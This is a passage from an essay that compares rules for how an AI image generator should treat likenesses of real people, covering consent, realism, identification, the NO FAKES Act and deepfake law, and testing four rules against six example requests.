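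Supporters of a consent right usually answer that the law can make exceptions for satire, news and criticism. That is sensible, but it abandons their conclusion, because a picture's purpose then decides whether anyone needs consent. Civil liberties groups also doubt that lists of exceptions work. FIRE, a free speech group, argues that the First Amendment fully protects nearly all the replicas that the NO FAKES Act would cover. In *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) objects that the list is closed, so any lawful kind of speech the drafters forgot becomes unlawful when made with AI. He also cites Senator Peter Welch, who told the Judiciary Committee that Congress needed the bill to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking Vermont congresswoman Becca Balint, because it "was not satire". Political criticism does not have to be satire to deserve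 protection, and the example shows how easily a politician's ally can treat an unwelcome picture as outside the exception.

Consent can also fail the people it should protect. Rothman describes two voice actors who sold recordings to a company called Lovo, which told them it would use the recordings only for research, then cloned their voices for its customers. Rothman calls such cases "deceptively-authorized", because the person signed but never agreed to that use. In a 2026 letter, EFF and other groups warned that a film extra who signs a release, or anyone who clicks through a platform's terms, could lose control of their own face for years. The best reply is to limit what consent covers. JD Supra reports that the Copyright Office would let people license the right to their replicas but not transfer it outright. A law could also require agreement to each use.

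Even perfect consent leaves the audience unprotected. A politician could authorise a lifelike video of a rescue that never took place.

### Restrict only what could pass for real

1. Generated pictures are dangerous because people take them for records of real events.
2. Nobody takes an obvious drawing for a record of a real event.
3. Any other harm that a drawing does is either slight or one that existing law already handles.
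4. So only pictures that could pass for real need new restrictions.

The Copyright Office adopted much of this in 2024. According to A&O Shearman, a law firm, it wanted a statute to target replicas "so realistic that they are difficult to distinguish from authentic depictions". EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025), a one-page briefing, grants that deceptive replicas can do real harm, for example by making people think that someone endorsed a product. It argues that existing law deals with many of these harms and that Congress might consider narrow fixes for the gaps. But EFF also holds that using a replica in news, commentary or art is often protected speech, so a realistic look is not enough, in its view, to justify restricting a picture. In *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), ITIF, a think tank that supports the bill, also asks Congress to tighten its definition of a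 digital replica before passing it, mainly for the sake of games.

Sexual pictures are the hardest case for this argument. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, points out that laws against pornographic deepfakes use words such as "forgery" and "false", yet typically cover pictures that a reasonable viewer could easily tell from a recording. He supports the laws but objects to their wording, because such pictures "cause harm irrespective of their truth or falsity". A deepfake depicts an event, as a drawing does, rather than recording it as a photograph does. Rothman agrees that a fake can humiliate someone without deceiving anyone, although the scale of the harm may differ. The philosopher Claire Benn tries to explain why people object to the *production* of pornography that uses images of them. If that objection is sound, it applies even to a picture that nobody else sees and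 that therefore deceives nobody.

A defender can reply that sexual pictures are a narrow exception and that the rest of the argument still holds. Sobel's analysis offers some support, because he concedes that American law disfavours banning expression simply for being outrageous. *Hustler*'s mock advertisement about Jerry Falwell and his mother was lawful even though it was outrageous and sexual. A ban on sexual drawings would have to leave room for crude political satire, and Hachfeld's pigs show how hard that is.

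Advertising causes a second problem, which an exception for sexual content does not solve. Viewers can know that a figure is a drawing, as with the cartoon LeBron James, and still believe that the person depicted has approved the product. Rothman makes the same point about fakes that are obviously unreal.

The last argument is that older law can handle whatever remains. This is reasonable advice for a legislature but much weaker advice for a company that makes an image generator. Ramsey (2024), a legal scholar, told a Senate committee that the First Amendment already allows the government to ban unauthorised uses of someone's likeness in obscene, fraudulent and misleading commercial speech. Obscenity law does not depend on realism, and actors can sue over a cartoon endorsement without a new statute. But if a company's rule covers only realistic pictures, its program will draw the explicit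 comic strip in seconds, and the nurse in it will have to seek a legal remedy afterwards.

Until December 2025, heirs in New York had a claim over a dead performer's digital replica only if it was likely to make the public think that somebody had authorised it, and a disclaimer in the credits could protect the maker. The state then removed both the deception requirement and the protection for disclaimers, but kept exceptions that include parody, satire, commentary and criticism, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) explains. The law still covers only digital replicas, so it doesn't apply to drawings.

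### Identify first, then judge

1. A picture that identifies nobody gives nobody a complaint about the use of their likeness.
2. Identifying someone is not wrong in itself, since newspapers, cartoons and films do it every day.
3. What makes an identifying picture wrong is some combination of its purpose, its realism and the harm it does.
4. So ask first whether a picture identifies someone, and if it does, judge it by purpose, realism and harm.

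Parts of this approach have supporters, though they divide the questions differently. Rothman asks whether the person authorised a fake and whether it deceives people, and she would still allow some unauthorised fakes, such as political commentary that misleads nobody. Her scheme covers only pictures and sounds that appear to be authentic recordings, so it would have to be extended to cover an ink drawing. The Copyright Office recommended a balancing test with several factors for free speech disputes.

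The claim about pictures of people who do not exist is true but limited. Rothman calls such pictures "fictional deepfakes" when they are lifelike. A fake photograph of an invented poll worker stuffing ballots identifies no one but could still mislead a whole county. A company therefore needs a separate rule against fabricated evidence, because checking whether a picture identifies a real person would not exclude it.

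The list in the third line omits consent, which has to count somewhere. An explicit drawing of an adult who asked for it differs from the same drawing of an adult who did not, because consent can change whether the picture harms anyone. Consent can matter in such cases without being required for every cartoon.

Critics of the NO FAKES exceptions make the most damaging objection, that judgement is slow and unpredictable. Inserra complains that phrases such as "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" encourage offended people to argue that a joke was made in bad faith. The coalition letter adds that platforms would have to judge whether something is satire and pay if they guessed wrong. People also abuse complaint systems. Inserra cites studies whose estimates of the share of copyright takedown requests that are improper range from 5 to 70 per cent. Software that checks billions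 of pictures a week cannot weigh each one as a judge would.

The solution is to do most of the judging beforehand. A company could publish its answers to common cases: users may mock a head of government in a drawing, funny or not, but they need an identifiable person's agreement to show that person in a sexual picture of any style or in a drawn endorsement. Only unusual requests would then need individual attention. Fixed answers lead to their own mistakes, and this set would block Hachfeld's pigs, which an American court would probably have protected. But a cartoonist could at least find out the rule before starting to draw.

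Identification comes first in the reasoning because without it nobody has a complaint about likeness. Software cannot always check identity first, however, because filters cannot recognize private people. A company can still refuse to turn any uploaded photograph into a sexual picture without identifying the person in it.

### Six requests under four rules

This section compares the arguments using six requests. The first five produce obvious drawings. The satirical cartoon shows the prime minister steering her ship onto the rocks. A pupil uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for a mocking cartoon to share. An office worker asks for a sexualised drawing of an adult colleague. A bakery wants a cartoon baker for its packaging and gets one with a well-known actor's eyebrows and grin. The unlabelled animal is a cat with the prime minister's silver bob but no glasses. The sixth request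 produces a lifelike picture. A user asks for an invented shopkeeper and gets the face of the woman in Leeds.

| Request | Drawings are not likenesses | Every likeness needs consent | Restrict only what looks real | Identify, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satirical cartoon of a head of government | Allow | Ask her | Allow | Allow |
| Mocking cartoon of a schoolmate | Allow | Ask the schoolmate | Allow | Refuse if degrading |
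| Sexualised drawing of a colleague | Allow | Ask the colleague | Allow | Refuse without consent |
| Mascot resembling an actor | Allow | Ask the actor | Allow | Refuse without consent if shoppers would recognise him |
| Chance double, lifelike | No answer | Ask the woman in Leeds | Restrict | Allow, and act if she complains |
| Cat with a politician's hair | Allow | Ask her, if viewers recognise her | Allow | Allow |

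The first and third rules give the same answer for all five drawings, which is probably why people confuse them. They differ in how the company can respond to a complaint. Under the first, it has to tell the office worker's colleague that the drawing does not show the colleague, which is false. Under the third, the realism rule, it can admit whom the drawing shows and reply that nobody took it for a photograph, which is true but does not answer the complaint.

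The consent rule gives defensible answers for the schoolmate, the colleague and the actor, which explains much of its appeal. It fails for the prime minister, who can block the cartoon by refusing consent. Nobody can follow it for the woman in Leeds, because neither the user nor the company knows that she exists. The realism rule restricts her picture, the one of the shopkeeper, because it looks real, and so would restrict every lifelike picture of an invented person. That is tolerable if the restriction is only a label, but not if the company has to refuse to make the picture.

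The last rule works least well for the schoolmate's cartoon. The company can see that the photograph shows a young face and that the request mentions a pig and a bin, but not whether the two pupils are friends who draw each other like this every week. OpenAI avoids the question by requiring consent for any uploaded photograph of a real person. For pictures of children, it seems better to refuse too much than to allow too much, even though this forbids some affectionate jokes. For a drawing of a head of government, it is better to allow too much, because refusing would restrict public criticism and she has other ways to respond.

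The company should allow the cat without deciding whether its hair identifies anyone, because the cat is harmless either way. A silver bob alone fits many women, and viewers might see the prime minister in the cat or just a cat in a wig. If a pet food company puts the same cat on its tins under the words "my favourite", the question matters again, because shoppers who see the prime minister might think she recommends the food.
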